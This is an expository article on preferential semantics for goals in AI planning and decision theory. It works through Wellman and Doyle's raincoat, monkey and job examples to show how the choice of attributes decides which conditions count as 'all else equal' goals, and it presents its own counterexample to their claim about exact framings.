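# How the description of outcomes changes which goals are desirable

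## Goals, preferences and "all else equal"

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a condition is desirable "all else equal" (*ceteris paribus*) when an agent prefers having it to lacking it while nothing else changes. People who use the phrase rarely list what "all else" includes, but whether a condition is desirable can depend on that list. Even if an agent's ranking of the possible results of its actions stays fixed, a condition such as wearing a raincoat can be desirable under one description of those results and not under another. The computer scientists Wellman and Doyle (1991) showed this in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* for the goals that planning programs pursue. They wanted designers to be able to check whether a program that works towards goals also acts in line with the preferences behind those goals.

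### Outcomes and preferences

An *outcome* is a possible result of acting, described in enough detail to cover everything the agent both cares about and can affect. For a planning program, it might be the state of the world after a plan has run, or the whole history of states over the agent's lifetime.

The agent's *preference order* ranks all the outcomes. For any two outcomes A and B, A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, and if both hold, the agent is indifferent between them. The order is also transitive, so if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

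Wellman and Doyle's own example involves a person who may or may not be wearing a raincoat, may or may not be out in the rain, and has a dog that may or may not have fleas. That makes eight outcomes. Suppose that staying out of the rain is worth 2 to her, a dog without fleas 1.5, and wearing the coat exactly when she needs it (on in the rain, off otherwise) 1. Adding up gives this order, from best to worst:

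| Coat | Out in the rain | Dog free of fleas | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | no | yes | 4.5 |
| on | no | yes | 3.5 |
| off | no | no | 3 |
| on | yes | yes | 2.5 |
| on | no | no | 2 |
| off | yes | yes | 1.5 |
| on | yes | no | 1 |
| off | yes | no | 0 |

Wellman and Doyle attach no numbers to the case. The values here are illustrative, and any others that put the eight rows in the same sequence would serve as well. (When actions have uncertain results, the agent must also rank probability distributions over outcomes, and then the sizes of the gaps begin to count. The difficulty with "all else equal" arises before any uncertainty comes in.)

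A *proposition* is a condition that holds in some outcomes and fails in others, and decision theorists treat it as the set of outcomes where it holds. "The dog has no fleas" is therefore the set of outcomes in the first, second, fourth and sixth rows. An *attribute* is one feature in a description of outcomes and has two or more possible values. Examples are whether a coat is on or off, the length of a commute, and the number of bananas in a bunch. The table uses three attributes to distinguish eight outcomes, but other lists of attributes could distinguish the same eight. Wellman and Doyle call any list that distinguishes them a framing.

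### Goals in a planning program

A planning program is given a description of the present situation, a set of available actions and a goal, and it searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. In the classic exercise, a hungry monkey is in a room with a movable box and a bunch of bananas that hangs from the ceiling, out of reach. In Feldman and Sproull's version (*Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, 1977), the program can have the monkey walk to an object, push it, climb it or eat it. Each action is defined by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. Given the goal that the monkey be fed, the program produces a plan in which the monkey walks to the box, pushes it under the bananas, climbs it and eats them.

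The goal only splits all possible states into those where the monkey has eaten and those where it has not. If the room has four boxes, there is a successful plan for each, and the goal gives no reason to use the near one. If no plan can succeed, the goal gives no guidance at all. Feldman and Sproull addressed this by assigning numerical values. Having eaten is worth 200. Climbing subtracts 20, the act of eating subtracts 5, walking subtracts 1 per unit of distance, and pushing subtracts its own amount. They also gave a value to the option "don't bother trying to eat".

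Goals in planners, like goals in ordinary speech, mix desire with intention. The monkey desires to be fed because it is better off that way, while a program that adopts a goal intends to bring it about. Either can exist without the other. A program that has settled on the plan above will pursue the state in which the monkey stands on the box, although standing there does not in itself benefit the monkey. A second bunch of bananas in the next building may also be desirable to a monkey that has no intention of going there. Wellman and Doyle set intention aside, referring readers to work on it by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, and accept that their account of goals is partial as a result. The dependence on description that they found concerns only desirability.

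### Goals as dominance

A preference order ranks single outcomes, but a condition corresponds to a set of outcomes, so deciding whether a condition is desirable requires a rule that extends the ranking to sets. Logicians call this the lifting problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) reviews several such rules. The simplest is dominance, which counts a condition as desirable if every outcome that satisfies it is at least as good as every outcome that does not.

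Dominance would be the right rule if the only two outcomes were bananas and no bananas, but real outcomes differ in many other ways. As Wellman and Doyle point out, the monkey may get its bananas quickly or slowly, get good ones or bad ones, slip on a peel along the way, or win the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse than many without. In Feldman and Sproull's figures, eating is worth 200, and climbing and eating use up 25, which leaves 175. If doing nothing is worth zero, and reaching and pushing the box uses up more than 175, the monkey ends up worse off than if it had sat still and stayed hungry.

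It would be odd to conclude that the monkey does not want bananas. The problem is with the rule, and it also appears in the table. The dog's owner surely wants it free of fleas, yet the outcome in which the dog has no fleas and she is out in the rain without a coat has a lower value (1.5) than the one in which the dog has fleas and she is indoors with her coat off (3).

Even in chess, which looks like the easiest case for dominance because winning seems to be all a player wants, Wellman and Doyle observe that a game can end in a draw and that its importance depends on the match or tournament around it. They also point out that a planner that considers only how to get bananas will probably waste a good deal of value along the way, but anyone who judges the plan only by whether it achieves that goal will find nothing wrong with it.

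### Only three grades

Dominance runs into worse trouble when an agent has several goals. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, proved a theorem about this which they titled "No tradeoffs". Take any number of goals, any two of them logically independent, so that either can hold or fail whatever the other does. Read each goal as dominance. Then:

1. an outcome that satisfies all the goals is at least as good as any outcome that does not;
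2. an outcome that satisfies at least one goal is at least as good as any outcome that satisfies none;
3. all the outcomes that satisfy some goals and miss others are exactly as good as one another.

As far as the goals are concerned, then, there are three grades: all satisfied, some satisfied, none satisfied.

The proof is short for two goals. *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) illustrates the theorem with two goals for a job, high pay and short hours. Under dominance, the first goal means that every high-paid job is at least as good as every low-paid job (the pay rule). The second means that every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours (the hours rule).

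The first claim holds because every job without both high pay and short hours has low pay or long hours. A job with low pay is no better than a job with both by the pay rule, and a job with long hours is no better by the hours rule. The second claim holds because a job with high pay is at least as good as a job with neither by the pay rule, and a job with short hours is at least as good by the hours rule.

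The third claim is that the jobs in between all have the same rank. Let A be a job with high pay and long hours, and B a job with low pay and short hours. A is at least as good as B by the pay rule, and B is at least as good as A by the hours rule, so the agent is indifferent between them. Let A′ be another job with high pay and long hours. By the same reasoning, A′ is exactly as good as B, and since the order is transitive, A and A′ are equally good too. Any two jobs of B's kind are equally good for the same reason.

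That last step also applies to differences other than pay and hours. Suppose A is around the corner from the worker's home and A′ is two hours away by train. Nobody has stated a goal about commuting, but as long as a low-paid job with short hours exists, the two rules together imply that A and A′ are equally good. The theorem allows such differences to matter within the top group and within the bottom group, but not in the middle, where most real choices fall.

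Adding goals does not add levels to the ranking of outcomes. Suppose there are ten goals, and compare X, which satisfies the first nine, with Y, which satisfies only the first. X is at least as good as Y because X satisfies the second goal and Y does not. Because the goals are independent, some outcome Z satisfies the tenth goal but not the first. Y is at least as good as Z because Y satisfies the first goal, and Z is at least as good as X because Z satisfies the tenth. Y is therefore at least as good as X, so the two rank equally even though X satisfies nine goals and Y only one.

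The agent can't avoid this result by declaring pay more important than hours, because A would then be better than B, which contradicts the hours rule. Doyle and Wellman's main complaint is that someone who has stated the two goals can no longer add that she would take the well-paid job with long hours over the other one, even though people do want to state their preferences piece by piece in this way. Strengthening "at least as good" to "better" in the two rules doesn't help, because A would then be better than B and B better than A, which no preference order allows. The 1994 version of the theorem also doesn't need full independence, only that each goal can hold without the other, so the only pairs of goals that avoid the result are those in which achieving one guarantees the other.

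### Comparing like with like

In all three papers, Doyle and his co-authors address this problem by comparing only *matched pairs* of outcomes. Two outcomes form a matched pair if the condition in question holds in only one of them and they agree in every other attribute. The condition is desirable if, in every matched pair, the outcome where it holds is at least as good as the other.

Holding all else equal resolves the problem with the dog's fleas. The table has four pairs of outcomes that differ only in fleas, one for each combination of coat and rain, and the outcome without fleas is better in every pair: 4.5 against 3, 3.5 against 2, 2.5 against 1, and 1.5 against 0. The earlier comparison between a flea-free dog with a wet owner and a flea-ridden dog with a dry owner is excluded because those outcomes also differ in rain. For the monkey, we compare having bananas with not having them,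 given the same waiting time, peel and lottery result.

Jobs A and B can also rank between the best and worst jobs again. If pay and hours are the only attributes, the two goals now require just four things. High pay is at least as good as low pay when both jobs have short hours, and again when both have long hours; short hours are at least as good as long hours at high pay, and again at low pay. These requirements don't compare A with B, even indirectly, so the worker may prefer either. Doyle and colleagues proved that, when goals concern separate features, an agent can rank two outcomes either way without contradicting any goal if neither outcome results from the other merely by giving up goals. The goals therefore no longer settle such choices, and an agent who has to pick between A and B needs to know more about its own preferences.

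The idea is older than AI planning. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright put it forward in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), as the principle that a preference between two states of affairs must hold both with and without any third condition that the comparison doesn't mention. In *Everything else being equal*, van Benthem, Roy and Girard (2007) give the example of someone who would rather lose her umbrella than her raincoat. She may reverse that preference if she also loses her boots in only one of the two cases, so the comparison has to treat the boots alike in both. According to Doyle and Wellman, however, von Wright neither identified nor addressed the difficulties in his treatment of "all else".

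Sometimes it is clear what to hold equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, *ceteris paribus*, but not when only the red is poisonous. Anyone would include poison among the things to hold equal, so this case doesn't contradict his preference.

Whether higher weekly pay is desirable, all else equal, depends on what "all else" includes. Suppose a worker earns 1,000 a week for 40 hours, or 25 an hour, and could earn 1,200 a week instead. If the hours stay the same, the alternative is 40 hours at 30 an hour, and few people would turn it down. If the hourly rate stays the same, the alternative is 48 hours at 25 an hour, and a parent of small children might well refuse it. Both ways of describing the jobs are complete, because weekly pay and hours together determine the hourly rate, and weekly pay and the hourly rate together determine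 the hours. The parent's ranking of the jobs is the same under either description.

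## How a list of attributes decides whether a goal is desirable

When a worker is offered 1,200 a week, the alternative she compares with her present job depends on whether her hours or her hourly rate stays the same. Wellman and Doyle make this dependence exact by defining a goal in terms of the agent's preference order and a list of attributes.

### Framings

Let Ω be the set of all outcomes. A framing is a one-to-one function

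φ: Ω → A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

where Aᵢ is the set of values that the i-th attribute can take. A framing thus gives each outcome a row of values, one for each attribute, and never gives two outcomes the same row. With weekly pay and hours as the attributes, the worker's present job has the row (1,000; 40). With weekly pay and hourly rate, the same job has the row (1,000; 25). Attributes can be numbers, as here, and a designer can turn a number into a proposition by choosing a target or a threshold, such as a working week of at most 40 hours.

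Because no two outcomes share a row, the row is enough to identify the outcome and its place in the preference order. Switching from one framing to another therefore loses no detail and changes no preference. In Wellman and Doyle's words, framings "just provide alternative names for existing outcomes". (Psychologists use the same word for changes of wording that do alter what people prefer, which is a separate matter.)

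A framing may have gaps, meaning combinations of attribute values that no outcome has. Wellman and Doyle write φ(Ω) for the set of combinations that some outcome has, and they call a framing *exact* if φ(Ω) contains every combination.

A framing is *redundant* if all but one of its attributes together determine the remaining one. Formally, there is an attribute i such that any two outcomes that agree on every other attribute also agree on i. A list with weekly pay, hours and hourly rate is redundant, since any two of the three determine the third. A framing is *preferentially redundant* if it has an attribute the agent doesn't care about, meaning she is indifferent between any two outcomes that differ only in that attribute.

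### Goals and matched pairs

To test whether a proposition γ is a goal, Wellman and Doyle split the framing into two parts, φ = ⟨α, β⟩. The first part, α, records whether γ holds. The second part, β, is the residual and records everything else on the list. Let ω_β be the residual of an outcome ω, and let ≿ mean "is at least as good as". Then γ is a *goal* in φ if, for every outcome ω,

(γ, ω_β) ≿ (¬γ, ω_β) whenever both rows are in φ(Ω).

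And γ is a *strict goal* in φ if γ is a goal in φ and ¬γ is not.

In every matched pair, the outcome that satisfies γ must be at least as good as its partner. If only one outcome has a given residual, it has no partner, so this requirement does not apply to it.

Four results are possible:

- γ is a strict goal if its side is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one.
- ¬γ is a strict goal if the reverse holds.
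- Neither is a goal if some pairs favour γ and others favour ¬γ.
- Both are goals, and neither is strict, if the agent is indifferent in every pair or if there are no pairs at all.

The test requires unanimity, so a single adverse pair among a thousand is enough to stop γ from being a goal. It does not take into account how many pairs favour each side, how likely each situation is or how much better one outcome is than the other.

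This fits the way people ordinarily talk. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, Hansson (2009) recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant better than a square table of much the same height, wood, finish and price. His list of these other characteristics determines which tables he has to compare.

Several later accounts also pair outcomes, but treat attributes as only one way of forming the pairs. Doyle and Wellman start by dividing the outcomes into classes whose members count as alike in all other respects. Van Benthem and colleagues build on that idea a logic in which comparisons between members of different classes don't count. *What is ceteris paribus preference?* uses a function that selects the relevant pairs directly. In Wellman and Doyle's version, each class consists of the outcomes that share a residual. Since the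 proposition has only two values and no two outcomes share a row, a class has at most two members. Only classes with two members supply a comparison.

Holding everything else equal does not remove the dependence on the list, because a longer list can leave fewer matched pairs to compare. The worker's weekly pay, for example, cannot rise while her hours and hourly rate both stay the same. With all three attributes on the list, there are no matched pairs for weekly pay, so higher pay and lower pay both count as goals and neither is strict.

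### The raincoat under three lists

In the raincoat example, p is the proposition that the agent has her coat on, q that she is out in the rain, and r that her dog has no fleas. Wellman and Doyle give these propositions and the direction of each preference, but not the numbers.

The table repeats the eight values and adds the attributes that the three framings use. "Indoors" is short for "not out in the rain".

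| Value | Coat on (p) | In the rain (q) | No fleas (r) | Coat on indoors (p ∧ ¬q) | Coat off indoors (¬p ∧ ¬q) | Coat on in the rain (p ∧ q) | Coat off in the rain (¬p ∧ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 3.5 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 2.5 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
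| 1.5 | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 0 | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |

**Coat, rain, fleas.** With p, q and r as the attributes, all eight combinations are possible, so the framing is exact. The residual of "coat on" consists of rain and fleas, which gives four matched pairs:

- in the rain, no fleas: 2.5 with the coat on, 1.5 with it off;
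- in the rain, fleas: 1 with the coat on, 0 with it off;
- indoors, no fleas: 3.5 with the coat on, 4.5 with it off;
- indoors, fleas: 2 with the coat on, 3 with it off.

Having the coat is better in the first two pairs and worse in the last two, so neither p nor ¬p is a goal. Being out of the rain is a goal, because it is better in all four pairs that differ only in rain (3.5 against 2.5, 2 against 1, 4.5 against 1.5, and 3 against 0). A dog without fleas is a goal too. As most people would expect, she wants to stay out of the rain and to have a healthy dog, and whether she wants a coat depends on the weather.

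The second framing keeps the attributes "coat" and "fleas" but replaces "in the rain" with "coat on indoors" and "coat off indoors". It still identifies every outcome, because she is in the rain exactly when both new attributes have the value "no".

In the outcome worth 2.5, she is in the rain with her coat on and the dog has no fleas. Its row is (coat on, no fleas, no, no). Changing only the coat gives (coat off, no fleas, no, no), the row of the outcome worth 1.5, so these two outcomes are a matched pair.

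Now take the outcome worth 3.5, in which she is indoors with her coat on. Its row is (coat on, no fleas, yes, no). Changing only the coat gives (coat off, no fleas, yes, no), a row in which her coat is off and she is also wearing it indoors. No outcome has that row, so the outcome worth 3.5 has no partner. The other three indoor outcomes have none either, for the same reason. Only two matched pairs remain:

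- no fleas: 2.5 with the coat on, 1.5 with it off;
- fleas: 1 with the coat on, 0 with it off.

She is in the rain in both pairs, and having the coat on is better in both. So p is a strict goal.

The agent still ranks being indoors without a coat (4.5) above being indoors with one (3.5). But on this list those outcomes now differ in three attributes (whether the coat is on, whether she has it on indoors and whether she has it off indoors), so all else is not equal between them.

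**Coat, fleas, coat on in the rain, coat off in the rain.** Wellman and Doyle don't spell out a list that gives the opposite result, although a theorem in the same paper implies that one exists. The mirror image of their second list will do. Here she is indoors exactly when both new attributes have the value "no". The outcomes in the rain now have no partners. For example, changing only the coat in the row of the outcome worth 2.5 would leave her without a coat while wearing one in the rain. The two matched pairs are:

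- no fleas: 3.5 with the coat on, 4.5 with it off;
- fleas: 2 with the coat on, 3 with it off.

Having the coat off is better in both, so ¬p is a strict goal.

The three framings describe the same eight outcomes, and the agent ranks them in the same order throughout. The rows and values in any one framing are enough to reconstruct those in the other two. The results differ because the test is applied to different pairs in each framing.

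### How gaps remove comparisons

The second and third framings each have four yes-or-no attributes, which give sixteen combinations of values. Eight of these belong to outcomes, and the other eight are gaps, which no outcome matches. If an outcome's partner would have fallen in a gap, that comparison is lost. Since a goal needs agreement in every matched pair, losing a pair can't stop a proposition from being a goal, but it can remove evidence against it. The gaps remove both pairs that count against the coat in the second framing and both pairs that count in its favour in the third.

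Doyle and colleagues reach the same verdict as the second framing in a different way. They leave out the dog, keep coat and rain as separate attributes, and suppose that the agent is in the rain. Having the coat on then becomes desirable because the indoor outcomes are no longer possible. They intend such suppositions to represent facts about the agent or her knowledge that rule outcomes out. The second framing leaves the same comparisons but rules nothing out, so the agent may still be able to go indoors and take off her coat, which she would like best.

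An everyday attribute can have the same effect as one like "coat on indoors", which may seem contrived. Add "getting wet" to the original list of coat, rain and fleas, and suppose that she gets wet exactly when she is in the rain without a coat. The outcomes worth 2.5 and 1.5 no longer match, nor do those worth 1 and 0, because she is dry in one outcome of each pair and wet in the other. The indoor pairs still match because she is dry in both outcomes, so ¬p becomes a strict goal. The coat's only benefit was to keep her dry, and holding wetness constant excludes that benefit from the comparison while keeping the drawback of wearing a coat indoors.

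That list is redundant, because coat and rain together determine whether she gets wet, but a ban on redundant lists would not prevent the result. Wellman and Doyle's own list is not redundant, because in the second framing each of the four attributes can change while the other three stay the same. The outcomes worth 2.5 and 1.5 differ only in "coat on", those worth 4.5 and 3 only in fleas, those worth 3.5 and 2.5 only in "coat on indoors", and those worth 4.5 and 1.5 only in "coat off indoors".

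Banning gaps would stop the choice of attributes from changing whether p is a goal for this agent. Any exact framing that includes "coat on" as an attribute must pair each of the four coat-on outcomes with a different one of the four coat-off outcomes, which can be done in 24 ways. One comes from replacing "in the rain" with "the coat suits the weather", which is true when the coat is on in the rain or off indoors. With the coat-on outcome first, the pairs are then 2.5 against 4.5, 1 against 3, 3.5 against 1.5, and 2 against 0. None of these pairs occurs in the original framing, but the result is the same, and neither p nor ¬p is a goal. This holds for every such exact framing because the best and worst outcomes both have the coat off. The best outcome is better than any coat-on outcome it could be paired with, and the worst is worse than any it could be paired with.

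There are many exact framings here. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines a *factorization* of a set, which amounts to an exact framing without the names of its attributes and values, and counts 1,681 of them for a set of eight elements. One has a single attribute with eight values, 840 have one attribute with two values and another with four, and 840 have three attributes with two values each. "Coat on" is an attribute in 96 of the 1,681.

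With a different number of outcomes, there may be no suitable exact framing. In an exact framing, multiplying together the number of values each attribute can take gives the number of outcomes. If one of the eight outcomes were impossible, seven would remain. Garrabrant proves that a set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, a single attribute with a separate value for each element, so "coat on" could not be one of the attributes. A yes-or-no attribute can belong to an exact framing only if "yes" and "no" hold in equally many outcomes. When they don't, any framing that includes the attribute has gaps.

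Doyle and Wellman give an example with five people: one tall and thin, one tall and trim, one medium and thin, one medium and trim, and one short and fat. Suppose that, other things equal, taller is better and thinner is better. These two preferences don't imply that the short, fat person comes last, though one would expect them to. Nobody else is short, so that person can't be compared with anyone on weight alone, and nobody else is fat, so they can't be compared on height alone. Their remedy is to add people, "real or fictitious". If there were also a short, trim person, the tall, trim person would be at least as good as the short, trim one, who would be at least as good as the short, fat one.

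In *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning* (1992), Wellman and Doyle fill gaps in a similar way. They assume that every combination of attribute values is an outcome, and note that one can meet this assumption by adding outcomes and extending the preference order to cover them. This was safe in that paper, where they built a measure of overall value from separate measures for single attributes. They add that it isn't safe for every purpose, and cite their own work on goals.

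The raincoat example shows why. A short, trim person is easy to imagine, and an agent could say how she would rank one. But to fill the gaps in the second framing of the raincoat example, she would have to rank an outcome in which her coat is off and yet she is wearing it indoors. She can have no real preference about that, so someone would have to invent its value. If the value were 3, the outcome would be worse than its partner, which is worth 3.5, and the pair would support wearing the coat as a goal. If the value were 4, the outcome would be better than its partner, and wearing the coat would no longer be a goal.

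## How far redescription can change the verdict

With coat, rain and fleas as the attributes, having the coat on is better in two matched pairs and worse in the other two, so a different list of attributes can change the verdict. Staying out of the rain looks more secure as a goal, because it is better in all four of its pairs. Wellman and Doyle state two propositions about how a verdict can change from one framing to another, but do not print the proofs. They also make an incorrect remark that, if true, would guarantee that staying out of the rain is a goal in every framing.

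### Goals that survive a new list

A framing affects the test for a goal only through its matched pairs, so two framings with the same matched pairs give the same result even if their attributes differ. As the framings with gaps showed, losing matched pairs can't stop a proposition from being a goal.

Wellman and Doyle express this in terms of residuals. Take two framings that both have γ as an attribute, φ = ⟨α, β⟩ and φ′ = ⟨α, β′⟩. Then φ *subsumes* φ′ if there is a function f such that

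β(ω) = f(β′(ω)) for every outcome ω.

In other words, an outcome's residual in φ′ determines its residual in φ. For example, the list of coat, rain and fleas subsumes the list that replaces rain with "coat on indoors" and "coat off indoors", because those two attributes together determine whether the agent is in the rain.

Proposition 1 says that if φ subsumes φ′, then:

1. if γ is a goal in φ, it is also a goal in φ′;
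2. if γ is a strict goal in φ′, then ¬γ is not a goal in φ.

For the first part, the two outcomes in any matched pair in φ′ have the same residual in φ′, so they have the same residual in φ and are a matched pair there too. Since γ is a goal in φ, the outcome with γ is at least as good as the other. This holds for every matched pair in φ′, so γ is a goal in φ′. For the second part, if γ is a strict goal in φ′, the outcome with γ is better than the other in at least one matched pair. That pair is also matched in φ, so ¬γ is not a goal in φ.

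The simplest way to get from φ to a framing that it subsumes is to add an attribute. This removes only the matched pairs whose outcomes differ in the new attribute. Both facts have counterparts among the axioms of van Benthem and colleagues' logic. Suppose an agent can move to a state at least as good as her present one without changing the truth value of any condition on some list. Under one axiom, the move is still available if the list is shortened. Under another, it is still available if a condition is added, provided that the condition has the same truth value before and after the move.

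Adding attributes can therefore never make a goal's opposite a strict goal, but it can make the goal empty, because no two outcomes then differ only in that goal's attribute. This happened to the worker's goal of higher pay once the list included both hours and hourly rate, which together determine pay.

### When both answers are available

Proposition 2 concerns cases like the coat. Suppose that in some framing neither γ nor ¬γ is a strict goal. Then, according to Wellman and Doyle, either the agent is indifferent about γ in every framing, or γ is a strict goal in one non-redundant framing and ¬γ is a strict goal in another non-redundant framing.

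The proof is easiest when the original framing gives a divided verdict, with at least one matched pair favouring γ and at least one favouring ¬γ. Take a pair that favours γ, and call its outcomes g (with γ) and n (without). Now describe all the outcomes with just two attributes, γ itself and a label. The outcomes g and n share one label, and every other outcome has its own.

Only g and n share a label, and they differ in γ, so this is a framing and g and n are its only matched pair. Since g is better than n, γ is a strict goal. If the shared label instead goes to a pair in which the ¬γ outcome is better, ¬γ is a strict goal.

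Neither framing is redundant, because neither the label nor γ determines the other. Outcomes g and n have the same label but differ in γ, and other outcomes match g in γ but have different labels.

As worded, however, the proposition is too broad. Neither γ nor ¬γ is a strict goal when *both* are goals, and both can be goals simply because there are no matched pairs. Suppose a monkey faces only two outcomes, bananas and no bananas, and prefers the first. If the outcomes are described by the attributes "has bananas" and "has eaten", and the monkey eats exactly when it has bananas, then the outcomes differ in both attributes. They therefore don't match, and neither having nor lacking bananas is a strict goal. Yet the monkey isn't indifferent, and no framing can make lacking bananas a strict goal, because the monkey prefers having them in the only possible comparison.

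The proposition does hold if neither γ nor ¬γ is a goal at all, as in the proof above. It also holds for every exact framing, where the only remaining case is that the agent is indifferent in every matched pair. Suppose that in this case some outcome g with γ is better than some outcome n without it. Because the framing is exact, g has an equally good partner without γ, and n has an equally good partner with γ. So there is also an outcome without γ that is better than one with it. (If n is better than g, the same argument works in reverse.) A framing with labels can then make either comparison the only one. Wellman and Doyle introduce the proposition by discussing ambiguity in an exact framing, so they may have had this version in mind.

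### The claim about exact framings

Wellman and Doyle write just before Proposition 1 that exact framings subsume all other framings, and conclude just after it that "goalhood in an exact framing implies goalhood in all framings". A designer could then test a condition once, in any exact framing, and rely on the result in every other framing.

The eight outcomes of the raincoat example refute this. Staying out of the rain is a goal when the attributes are coat, rain and fleas, and that framing is exact. A second framing keeps coat and rain but replaces fleas with the condition "q if and only if r", which is true when the agent is out in the rain and her dog has no fleas, or when she is indoors and her dog has fleas. This framing is also exact, because all eight combinations of its attributes are possible, and we can work out whether the dog has fleas from whether the agent is in the rain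 and whether the condition is true.

The matched pairs for rain are now these:

| Coat | q if and only if r | Out of the rain | In the rain | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | true | 2 (fleas) | 2.5 (no fleas) | in the rain |
| on | false | 3.5 (no fleas) | 1 (fleas) | out of the rain |
| off | true | 3 (fleas) | 1.5 (no fleas) | out of the rain |
| off | false | 4.5 (no fleas) | 0 (fleas) | out of the rain |

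In the first row, holding the new condition equal means the dog gets fleas when the agent comes in from the rain. She gains 2 by being indoors, but loses 1 because she no longer needs the coat she has on and 1.5 because of the fleas, for a net loss of 0.5. That one pair is enough to disqualify staying out of the rain as a goal. Being out in the rain isn't a goal either, because it is worse in the other three pairs.

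The mistake is in the statement about subsumption. If the list of coat, rain and fleas subsumed the new one, we could tell from the new residual alone whether the dog has fleas. But we can't, because that residual consists of the coat and the condition "q if and only if r", and we would also need to know about the rain.

An exact framing hardly ever subsumes another exact framing. If one subsumed another, it would contain all of the other's pairs, and since each framing gives every outcome exactly one partner, the two sets of pairs would have to be identical. An exact framing does subsume any list from which one can recover its residual, such as a list that adds attributes to the framing's own list. The lists with gaps that changed the verdict on the coat are all of this kind, so they don't reveal the error.

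Neither of Wellman and Doyle's tests for a defective list rules out the attribute "q if and only if r", though it may seem artificial. The new framing isn't redundant, since any of its attributes can change while the other two stay the same. It isn't preferentially redundant either, because changing the new attribute alone always changes whether the dog has fleas, and the agent always cares about that. Excluding such attributes would require some other reason.

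There appears to be no published correction. Doyle and Wellman left the proofs out of their 1994 paper and referred readers to a fuller one, "Contextual equivalence and ceteris paribus comparatives", which Doyle's *Curriculum Vitae* (2000) still listed as in preparation. The counterexample above is original to this report. It does not affect Proposition 1 or the raincoat example, since neither relies on the claim that exact framings subsume all others.

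### Goals that hold in every framing

If passing the test in an exact framing doesn't guarantee that a goal holds everywhere, a guarantee requires a stronger condition. The derivation of that condition below is also original and needs only the 1991 definitions.

The construction with labels never required g and n to have been a matched pair before. Any outcome with γ and any outcome without it can share a label, and they are then the only matched pair. It follows that:

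γ is a goal in every framing if and only if every outcome with γ is at least as good as every outcome without it.

If the condition on the right holds, no matched pair in any framing can count against γ. If it fails, some outcome without γ is better than some outcome with it. If those two outcomes are given the same label, γ fails the test and ¬γ becomes a strict goal.

Here is what this does to staying out of the rain:

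| Value | In the rain | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | no | A |
| 3.5 | no | B |
| 3 | no | C |
| 2.5 | yes | D |
| 2 | no | D |
| 1.5 | yes | E |
| 1 | yes | F |
| 0 | yes | G |

Only the outcomes labelled D match, and the one in the rain is better, so being out in the rain is a strict goal for an agent who values staying out of it at 2. The same method can make her dog having fleas a strict goal. This happens if the outcome worth 3, where she is indoors without a coat and the dog has fleas, has the same label as the outcome worth 2.5, where she is in the rain with her coat on and the dog has no fleas.

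The condition is again dominance, the rule under which a monkey can't be said to want bananas if it could get them and still end up worse off. To satisfy it, a goal has to outweigh everything else put together. The worst outcome out of the rain is worth 2, and the best outcome in the rain is worth 2.5, with 1 for the coat and 1.5 for a dog without fleas. If the agent valued a dog without fleas at 1 or less, the best outcome in the rain would be worth at most 2, and staying out of the rain would be a goal in every framing.

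An agent can have one priority of this kind, but a second can restrict how she ranks outcomes. If two goals hold in every framing, and each can be achieved without the other, the theorem about dominance goals leaves only three grades of outcome. All the outcomes that achieve exactly one of the goals must be equally good. The agent in the raincoat example doesn't rank any two outcomes equally, so whenever two of her goals hold in every framing, achieving one of them guarantees achieving the other.

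There are 254 propositions about the eight outcomes that are neither always true nor always false, one for each way of choosing some but not all of the outcomes. Only seven of these are her goals in every framing: being in the best outcome, being in one of the best two, and so on up to the best seven. The best two outcomes are those in which she is out of the rain *and* her dog has no fleas, and the best six are those in which she is out of the rain *or* her dog has no fleas. Both of these compound conditions are therefore goals in every framing, although neither staying out of the rain nor having a dog without fleas is one by itself.

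The desirability of every goal that can be outweighed depends on how outcomes are described. Such goals include nearly everything people would ordinarily call desirable, so Wellman and Doyle understate the point when they say in their conclusion that this is true "for some goals".

### A limit on exact framings

The framing that makes being out in the rain a strict goal has gaps, because only eight of the fourteen possible combinations of its two attributes (two values for rain, seven for the label) are outcomes. The exact framing with "q if and only if r" changed the verdict less, since staying out of the rain stopped being a goal but being in the rain didn't become one.

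This holds whenever there are finitely many outcomes. If γ is a strict goal in one exact framing, then ¬γ is not a goal in any exact framing. The proof, again original, uses a sum.

Let u(ω) be the value of outcome ω, using any numbers that put the outcomes in the agent's order. In an exact framing with γ as an attribute, each outcome with γ has exactly one partner without it, and no outcome is left over. Call the pairs (g₁, n₁), (g₂, n₂), up to (gₘ, nₘ). Adding up the differences gives

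[u(g₁) − u(n₁)] + … + [u(gₘ) − u(nₘ)] = (total value of all outcomes with γ) − (total value of all outcomes without γ).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which outcomes are partners, so the sum is the same in every exact framing. If γ is a strict goal in one exact framing, none of the differences is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive. If ¬γ were a goal in another, none of the differences in that framing would be positive, so the sum couldn't be positive. Therefore γ can't be a strict goal in one exact framing while ¬γ is a goal in another.

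The outcomes in which one stays out of the rain total 13, and those in which one doesn't total 5. With coat, rain and fleas as the attributes, the differences within the four pairs of outcomes are 1, 1, 3 and 3. With "q if and only if r" in place of fleas, they are −0.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 4.5. Both sets add up to 8, the difference between the two totals. Redescription can change how this 8 is divided among the pairs, and may make one or more of the differences negative, but it can't make all of them negative.

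The same sum confirms that neither "coat on" nor "coat off" is a strict goal in any exact framing. A strict goal needs the differences to have a positive sum, but here they always add up to zero, because the four outcomes with the coat on total 9 and so do the four with it off.

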